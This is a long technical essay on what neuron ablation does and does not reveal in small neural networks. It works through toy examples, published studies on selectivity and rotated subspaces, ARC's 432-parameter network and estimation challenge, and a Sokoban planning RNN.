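A mask with 95% accuracy has a weight of 19, while one with 50% accuracy has a weight of 1. Dividing each weight by the total gives the mask's probability. If the masks that keep a unit have nearly all the probability, the task needs that unit. If they have almost none, the unit interferes with the task, and if they have about half, it makes little difference.

The yes-or-no network shows how redundancy appears in this distribution. The weight is infinite at 100% accuracy, so suppose the network scores 99% with either neuron or both, and 50% with neither. Each of the three cases with at least one neuron present then has weight 99, and the case with neither has weight 1. Neuron A is present with probability 198/298, or 66%, so it seems only modestly important. But B's presence depends strongly on A's, since B is present 50% of the time when A is present and 99% of the time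 when A is absent.

Nam and colleagues tested a feedforward network trained to predict the features of 350 animals. In each of its 36 tasks, the network predicts one class of feature, such as an animal's category, and a layer of 24 units represents the current task. They masked the units in this layer and repeated the analysis on ten trained copies of the network. Many highly active units had little importance.

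Knowing that a successful mask includes a particular unit reduced the uncertainty about which task the mask belonged to by about 4.2%. Knowing the whole mask reduced that uncertainty by 82.6%. Nam and colleagues conclude that the network represents tasks by combinations of units. This doesn't require strong interactions between units, since 24 separate reductions of 4.2% would add up to about 100%. Their direct measure of dependence between units was also small, at 4.6%. The experiment is therefore better evidence that many units contribute to each task than that they back each other up.

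Calculating the exact distribution for 24 units and 36 tasks took nearly 100 GPU-hours. The researchers also trained a second network to generate masks in proportion to their weights, which took about 1% as much computation. Its results differed from the exact ones by small but statistically significant amounts. They warn that training this network gets harder as the number of units grows, and they tested the method on only one model and dataset. An AlgZoo network with sixteen neurons has 1/256 as many masks as the 24-unit layer, so it doesn't need the approximation.

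### Where joint ablation misleads

Each additional removal can take the network further from its normal states. This is a particular problem for Shapley values because they give equal weight to every number of missing neurons. In a sixteen-neuron network, a neuron's removal from the intact network gets only one sixteenth of the weight in its Shapley value. Half of the weight goes to its removal from networks that have already lost at least eight of the other fifteen neurons.

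Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, replacing the activity of the 26 heads in the circuit for naming the recipient lowered the logit margin by 4.75, but replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Replacing the remaining heads lowered the margin by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit had already been replaced, because in that case they shifted the output towards the wrong name. The contribution of these heads in the damaged model is therefore a poor guide to what they do in the intact one.

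The researchers also gradually moved individual heads' activity from its normal value to the replacement. The interaction with the rest of the model grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

The replacement value can even reverse the sign of an interaction. In the yes-or-no network, a silent neuron does no harm because the other one still signals yes, but a neuron that wrongly signals yes can't be overruled:

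| Replacement for A, B or both | Accuracy, one replaced | Accuracy, both replaced | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | −50 |
| Value from a random input | 75% | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | +50 |

All three replacements are values that the neurons normally take. Only zero reveals the redundancy, because it is the constant that does the least damage to a single neuron. A negative score therefore means that the network can tolerate this replacement, and repeating the sweep with another value shows how far the tolerance extends.

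Interaction scores also depend on the scale of the measure. Suppose the network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8, removing either neuron lowers it to 0.4, and removing both lowers it to 0.2. On the probability scale, the score is −0.6 − (−0.8) = +0.2, which looks like saturation. On the log-loss scale, removing either neuron adds ln 2 to the loss and removing both adds 2 ln 2, so the score is zero.

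Geneticists face the same problem when they combine two mutations. *Resolving discrepancies between chimeric and multiplicative measures of higher-order epistasis* describes two standard definitions of "no interaction", one in which the effects add and one in which they multiply. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, which concerns interactions between genes and environment, points out that any non-linear rescaling of an additive measure creates interactions that can be detected with enough data. Some interactions remain under every rescaling that preserves the order of the values, as when a gene raises a trait in one environment and lowers it in another.

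The redundancy in the yes-or-no network is equally robust to rescaling. Removing each neuron alone does not change the score, but removing them together lowers it, so the interaction is negative on any such scale. The hand-built network's +12.5 is less robust, because stretching the lower part of the accuracy scale enough would make it zero or negative.

Accuracy is also limited as a measure because a badly damaged network usually performs at about chance. If removing either of two neurons alone lowers accuracy by more than half the gap between intact accuracy and chance, the pair's score will normally be positive, however the neurons are connected. In the 432-parameter network, that gap is 85.3 points, so any two neurons that each lower accuracy by more than about 43 points when removed will appear to saturate. For these pairs, it is better to use the logit margin or to remove the neurons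 at a single step, where the damage may be small enough to detect an interaction in either direction.

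## What damage does and does not say about function

If the replacement value is sensible, ablating control neurons does less damage, and performance drops only on one kind of input, X, the researcher can conclude that the network needs the neuron to handle X as well as it did before the ablation. Concluding that the neuron itself performs the computation for X could still be wrong, even if every measurement is correct.

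### Needing a neuron that doesn't carry the answer

A neuron may only supply a constant that keeps other neurons above zero. If so, the damage disappears when the neuron is held at its mean. The harder case is a neuron whose variation is unrelated to the answer but still necessary for the network to work.

Suppose a network has to answer yes or no, and ignore the one-step delay between hidden neurons. Neuron B computes

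    B = ReLU(s + m - C + 1)

Here s is 1 if the correct answer is yes and −1 if it is no, m is an irrelevant quantity spread evenly between 0 and 10, and neuron C holds m. The network outputs yes if B exceeds 1. C cancels m, so B is 2 when the correct answer is yes and 0 when it is no, and the network is always right.

With C held at its mean of 5, B exceeds 1 whenever s + m exceeds 5. The network then classifies a yes correctly only if m is above 4 and a no correctly only if m is at most 6, so accuracy falls to 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Zeroing C gives 55%, and resampling it gives 59.5%. All three replacements reduce accuracy, even though C's activity is independent of the correct answer.

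Choosing the donor sequence more carefully shows that C carries m rather than the answer. Copying C's value from a sequence with the same m and the opposite answer does no damage, while copying it from a sequence with the same answer and a different m lowers accuracy to about 60%. But the researcher has to think of m before running this test, and might get the idea from C's incoming weights but not from the ablation scores.

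### Double dissociations without separate modules

David Plaut's *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995) gives a counterexample to the usual interpretation of double dissociations. Some patients with brain damage read concrete words better than abstract ones, and a few show the reverse. Plaut examined a network that pronounces words by way of their meaning. Damage to one set of connections mainly impaired abstract words, and severe damage to another set mainly impaired concrete words. The network used both sets for all words, so neither was a module for one kind of word.

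The hand-built two-neuron network is an even simpler case. Removing each neuron in turn at the last step produces a perfect double dissociation, although both perform the same operation, subtracting one number from the other and keeping the result if it is positive.

Plaut also compared many random lesions of the same size in the same place and found that their effects varied, so a single damaged network, like a single patient, could mislead. A single-neuron sweep avoids this problem because the researcher can remove every neuron and report every result. The problem returns if the researcher then picks the most impressive of the 120 pairs in a sixteen-neuron network. Choosing the pair on one set of sequences and calculating its index on another removes most of the bias this introduces.

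### Transistors for video games

For *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording simulated the 6502, a 1970s chip that engineers already understood. They disabled each of its roughly 3,500 transistors in turn while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall. Nearly half of these lesions had no effect, and nearly as many stopped all three games. A few transistors were essential to just one game, so the usual inference from lesions would be that some of them are specialised for Donkey Kong.

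The chip's transistors form small circuits, such as adders, that any program can use, so no transistor is devoted to a game. A game fails if it needs a circuit that the lesion has broken. The lesion results were correct, but the labels were wrong because the conditions were whole games, which don't correspond to the operations that the hardware performs.

Researchers face the same choice in an RNN, as Driscoll and colleagues found when a cluster that looked shared across tasks turned out to serve one kind of computation. In a small network, researchers can also check a neuron's function more directly by measuring how removing it changes the other hidden neurons as well as the final answer. According to ARC's formulas, removing neuron 4 of the 432-parameter network should stop neuron 2 from following the running maximum. Observing that effect would tell researchers far more about what neuron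 4 does than a drop in accuracy would.

### Selective neurons and important neurons

Researchers often start with the neurons that are easiest to interpret, such as a neuron in an image classifier that responds only to cats. In *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, Morcos and Barrett (2018) deleted neurons from image classifiers to test whether easily interpreted neurons matter more than others. They found little relationship between how selective a neuron was for one class and how much damage deleting it caused, and neurons with no obvious preference were just as important.

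Selectivity predicted damage poorly in the earlier comparison partly because damage was measured by overall accuracy. With a thousand classes, even a severe loss on one barely changes the average. Bolei Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison class by class in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018). They confirmed that selectivity is a poor guide to the loss in overall accuracy, but found that removing a single unit could substantially reduce accuracy on a few particular classes. Selectivity, together with other properties of the unit, predicted that loss well.

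In *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (2020), Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos changed selectivity during training. One network kept its accuracy when they reduced selectivity by a factor of 2.5, and another gained more than two percentage points of accuracy from a reduction. Increasing selectivity made every network worse. So a trained network may contain selective neurons that matter for particular classes, although a different network could do the same job without them.

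Morcos and Barrett also report that removing neurons did more damage to networks that had memorised their training images than to networks that generalised to new ones. A network that generalises well may therefore have fewer single neurons whose removal does much damage. This may not hold for networks as small as AlgZoo's, because sixteen neurons leave little room for redundancy.

### Computations that no single neuron owns

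Removing neurons one at a time assumes that the neuron is the right unit of analysis. A network can keep two computations separate even if every neuron contributes to both. For example, suppose p and q are independent and each is 1 or −1. Neuron A's activity is p + q and neuron B's is p − q. The network's output is A + B, or 2p, for task 1 and A − B, or 2q, for task 2.

Zeroing A leaves p − q as the signal for task 1 and q − p as the signal for task 2. Each signal gives the correct answer when p and q differ and is zero when they are equal, so accuracy is 75% on each task with ties broken at random. Zeroing B also gives 75% on both tasks. Accuracy therefore falls by 25 points in all four cases, and the double dissociation index is zero.

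The researcher can instead describe the same state with two new axes, turned by 45°:

    u = (A + B) / sqrt(2)     (depends only on p)
    v = (B - A) / sqrt(2)     (depends only on q)

Setting u to zero and converting back gives A = q and B = −q. Accuracy on task 1 falls to chance, while task 2 is still perfect. Removing v does the reverse, and the index is 0.50. In a larger network, each task may need several such axes, which together span a subspace. The subspace is rotated if its axes are perpendicular to each other but don't line up with single neurons.

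Sometimes a rotation isn't enough to separate two variables. If A holds p + q and B holds q, then p changes the state along the direction (1, 0) and q changes it along (1, 1). These directions are 45° apart, so no perpendicular axes can line up with both. A general invertible linear map can still separate them, because it can stretch and skew the axes as well as rotate them.

Saha and colleagues tested all these possibilities in October 2026. They trained RNNs with 256 hidden neurons on 11 tasks, using softplus in some networks and tanh in others, and all the networks exceeded 95% accuracy on every task. They mainly compared two tasks that have no computation in common, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger.

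For each kind of map, they looked for one part of the hidden state that could support the first task, another that could support the second, and a remainder. They then ran the network on new trials, setting one part to zero at every time step. The double dissociation index came out as follows:

| How the parts were chosen | Softplus | tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of neurons, ranked by fractional task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
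| Sets of neurons, chosen by optimisation | 0.59 to 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Rotated subspaces | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces from a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The tanh networks therefore keep the two tasks partly separate, but not in separate neurons. Rotation also improved the result for softplus. General linear maps scored slightly lower than rotations for softplus even though they include every rotation, so the search missed the best linear map.

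The researchers fitted the subspaces to the tasks rather than deriving them from the network alone. They trained each map together with simple linear readouts so that each part could produce its own task's correct outputs. Every 100 rounds of training, they measured the damage from removing the parts, and they kept the version with the most selective damage. A method this flexible might create a separation that the network doesn't use.

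Several controls count against that. The same method failed on pairs of tasks with shared computations. Even with the best settings, the index reached only 0.052 for a decision task paired with a delayed version of itself, and 0.048 for one paired with a version that required ignoring a second stimulus. (Both figures are for softplus, and the tanh scores were lower still.)

The strictest controls used a different problem, in which the network sees noisy motion and colour signals and a cue tells it which to judge. In ten tanh networks, the fitted linear maps gave an average index of 0.261. Random maps with exactly the same amount of stretching gave 0.0009, and maps fitted to shuffled answers gave 0.010. Rotations failed on this problem, with scores near zero at every subspace size from 2 to 50 dimensions. Removing the parts from the linear maps had these effects on accuracy:

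| Part removed | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Remainder | 72.4% | 72.0% |

Removing the motion subspace reduced motion judgements to chance and hardly affected colour judgements. The remainder mattered about equally for both, so the network isn't simply two separate modules.

Saha and colleagues also used regression, a standard method, to find the single direction that best predicts each variable. The motion direction accounted for 77% of the variation in motion strength, and the colour direction for 76% of that in colour strength. Removing either one changed accuracy by less than 0.5%, so a direction can predict a variable very well without the network depending on it. The researchers conclude that the network spreads the necessary computation over more dimensions. They fitted each direction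 to the last moment of the stimulus but removed it throughout the trial, so they may also have missed directions that mattered earlier.

ReLU networks can also hold quantities in rotated directions. In the 432-parameter network, the activities of neurons 2 and 4 sum to the largest number so far, so the maximum lies along the pair's (1, 1) direction. At a new maximum, neither neuron holds it alone. Removing that direction can leave negative activities, which ReLU neurons can't output. If neuron 2 holds 3 and neuron 4 holds 0, subtracting their shared component leaves 1.5 and −1.5. A replacement would have to keep both activities at zero or above, for example by copying the pair's values from another sequence.

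### Ablations and weights in the 432-parameter network

Almost all of Keane's ablations of the AlgZoo network badly hurt its accuracy, which showed that the network uses nearly all its neurons. ARC found formulas for what five of those neurons compute, but it did so by analysing the weights.

ARC also used the formulas to design a network by hand with 22 hidden neurons. It computes ten maxima, each leaving out a different input number, and finds the second-largest number with 99% accuracy, which shows that the idea is good enough to solve the task. This doesn't prove that the trained network solves it that way, because most of the trained network's sixteen neurons have no known counterpart among the 22.

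Keane later made progress with the weights as well, for sequences in which only the two largest numbers are nonzero. Keane worked out which neurons are active at each step, deleted the inactive ones from W_hh, and multiplied the resulting matrices. Once the pattern of activity is fixed, the steps after the second nonzero number combine into one linear operation.

That operation affects the logits through very few directions. Three directions account for 94% to 98% of the variation in the logits when the largest number comes first, and one direction accounts for 87% to 93% when the second largest comes first. If many neurons contribute to those directions, that may explain why removing almost any neuron does serious damage.

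### Predicting accuracy from the weights

ARC doesn't count the five formulas as an explanation of the network, because nobody has turned them into a good estimate of its accuracy. ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it comes from the weights rather than from sample runs. One could make a mechanistic estimate before any analysis by guessing that a network choosing among ten positions is right 10% of the time, but for this network that is wrong by 85 percentage points.

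One way to grade an estimate is to compare its mean squared error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. For the 432-parameter network, sampling 10,000 sequences takes about 29 million multiplications and gives a typical error of 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic method has to do at least as well with the same number of multiplications. One close estimate could be luck, so ARC suggests adding enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy substantially and averaging the squared error over many noisy versions of the network.

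Sampling is hard to beat for estimating a quantity like accuracy, but it does badly with rare events. In an example from ARC's *Competing with sampling*, an output requires three independent conditions, and estimating its probability directly would take roughly 10^18 samples. Someone who knows about the conditions can estimate the probability of each one separately and multiply the results, which takes about three million samples.

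ARC's second test, surprise accounting, is stricter. It adds the information that an explanation takes from the weights to any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy. For the 10-parameter network, the signs and sizes of the weights account for 14 bits, and four comparisons between coefficients add another 4. Two pairs of coefficients agree to about one part in 2,048, which adds 11 bits per pair. The total is about 40 bits. ARC considers this explanation a full understanding because training plausibly had to supply about that much information to select such an accurate network.

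The analysis of the 10-parameter network went through every region where the network is linear. This doesn't scale, since sixteen neurons over ten steps have up to 2^160 patterns of active and silent neurons. In January 2026, ARC therefore challenged researchers to find a method that matches sampling on the 432-parameter network. As of December 2026, no published method appears to have done so.

ARC has made progress on feedforward networks with random, untrained weights, which are a different kind of network. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (May 2026) presents a method that follows an approximate probability distribution through the layers instead of running the network on examples. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes matched the error of sampling with less than a hundredth of the operations. The accompanying paper, *Estimating the expected output of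 wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), conjectures that a mechanistic method can match any estimation procedure if it also has access to the history of training.

The 432-parameter network is difficult for this approach because it is narrow, it applies its weights ten times in a row, and its activity has structure from training that the approximation leaves out. When ARC announced a public contest on random networks in mid-2026, it still described good estimates for trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models". According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the second phase of the contest used networks with 1,024 neurons per layer and closed to entries on 17 October.

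In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director explains that the organisation wants more than a measured score because someone who knows why a model is accurate on its training data could predict when its accuracy will fall on different data. An ablation score can't support such a prediction by itself, because it measures the damage only on the inputs the researcher tested.

A less demanding version of ARC's test would be useful alongside any sweep. Before removing a neuron, the researcher predicts the damaged network's accuracy from the proposed mechanism. For the hand-built network, the equations give exact predictions that a run can check. For the 432-parameter network, the sixteen damaged versions could serve the same purpose as ARC's noisy ones. If an account predicts the intact network's accuracy but not that of any damaged version, its one correct prediction is probably a coincidence.

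### Combining ablation with weights in a Sokoban network

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) successfully combined ablation and weight analysis in a much larger RNN. The network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them. It has 96 channels in three layers, and each channel is a grid with one neuron for each square of the board.

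They looked at the activity and identified 59 channels that seemed to store the planned path of a box or the player. A channel for "right", for instance, is active on the squares from which a box will later move right. The other 37 mostly held short-term information, such as the next move.

The division between path channels and other channels was tested by setting a channel's stored value from the previous step to zero and letting the network recompute it from the current observation and the other channels. This removes the channel's memory without silencing the channel, so its activity stays closer to normal. Clearing the 59 path channels lowered the rate of solved puzzles by 57.6%, and clearing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. The path group was larger, but clearing only 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the rate by 41.3%.

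These ablations show that the path channels hold information the network needs over time, but not how it makes a plan. To find out, Taufeeque and colleagues examined the weights between channels. Some weights extend a path one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Others make the channels for different directions inhibit each other on the same square, so that the strongest suppresses the rest.

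Both readings led to predictions that an intervention could test. When a puzzle has two equally good routes, the network normally settles on one, but both stayed active when the researchers zeroed the weights between the "down" and "right" channels. They also multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, and the network solved a 40 by 40 board even though it had trained only on 10 by 10 boards.

Earlier researchers had trained linear probes to read the plan from the network's activity. The probes predicted moves well but were less effective at changing them. Editing the player's path through a probe changed the next move as intended in 20.7% of cases, compared with 53.2% for editing the channels directly. For boxes, the figures were 82.5% and 86.3%, a difference within the margins of error. Taufeeque and colleagues say the probes were less effective because they give weight to channels that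 merely correlate with the plan.

The account is incomplete because 21 of the 96 channels have no label. But the main mechanisms also appeared in four networks trained from other seeds, and the ablations tested specific claims about the weights, so function did not have to be inferred from the damage alone.

### Following a small disturbance

Researchers can also supplement ablation by calculating how a small change to the hidden state would affect later states, multiplying the Jacobians of the steps it passes through. *Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator* (Hazelden, 2026) collects these products for every pair of time steps, which maps the source of a disturbance to its later effects.

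Two linear networks show why activity alone can't provide this map. In both, y halves at each step and x shrinks by a tenth, but in the second, y also feeds into x with a weight of 1. Their matrices have the same eigenvalues, and if y starts at zero, it stays there and both networks produce the same activity. Raising y by 1 never affects x in the first network, but in the second it raises x by 1 after one step, 1.4 after two and 1.51 after three.

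In a 256-neuron RNN trained on the 15 tasks of Driscoll and colleagues, Hazelden found that training created long-lasting effects where a task needed memory. In a task where the network had to remember a direction, 35% of the response was long-range, compared with 1.7% in a task where it had to react at once. Before training, both figures were about 0.05%.

The responses also identified which parts of different tasks share a computation. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.920, better than the covariance of the activity (0.852) but slightly worse than task variance (0.941), so Hazelden presents the method as a complement to others.

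For neurons 2 and 4 of the 432-parameter network, ARC's approximate weights give the response directly. Once the running maximum is positive, there are only two possible Jacobians, with neuron 2 in the first row and neuron 4 in the second:

    number below the maximum:   J = (( 1,  1), ( 0,  0))
    number sets a new maximum:  J = (( 1,  1), (-1, -1))

Ranking neurons by damage does not show how an error moves between them or how long it lasts. The first matrix moves any disturbance of the pair into neuron 2, and applying it again changes nothing, so the error stays in memory. The second matrix gives the two neurons equal and opposite errors. Because these errors sum to zero, multiplying them by either matrix at the next step gives zero, so neither neuron has any error left one step after a new maximum.

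The calculation is reliable only while the same neurons stay active. In the sequence 1, 3, 2, zeroing neuron 4 after the 3 makes the 2 register as a new maximum, so neuron 4 switches on and holds 1. Calculating from the matrices gives 0 instead, and only running the damaged network reveals the error.
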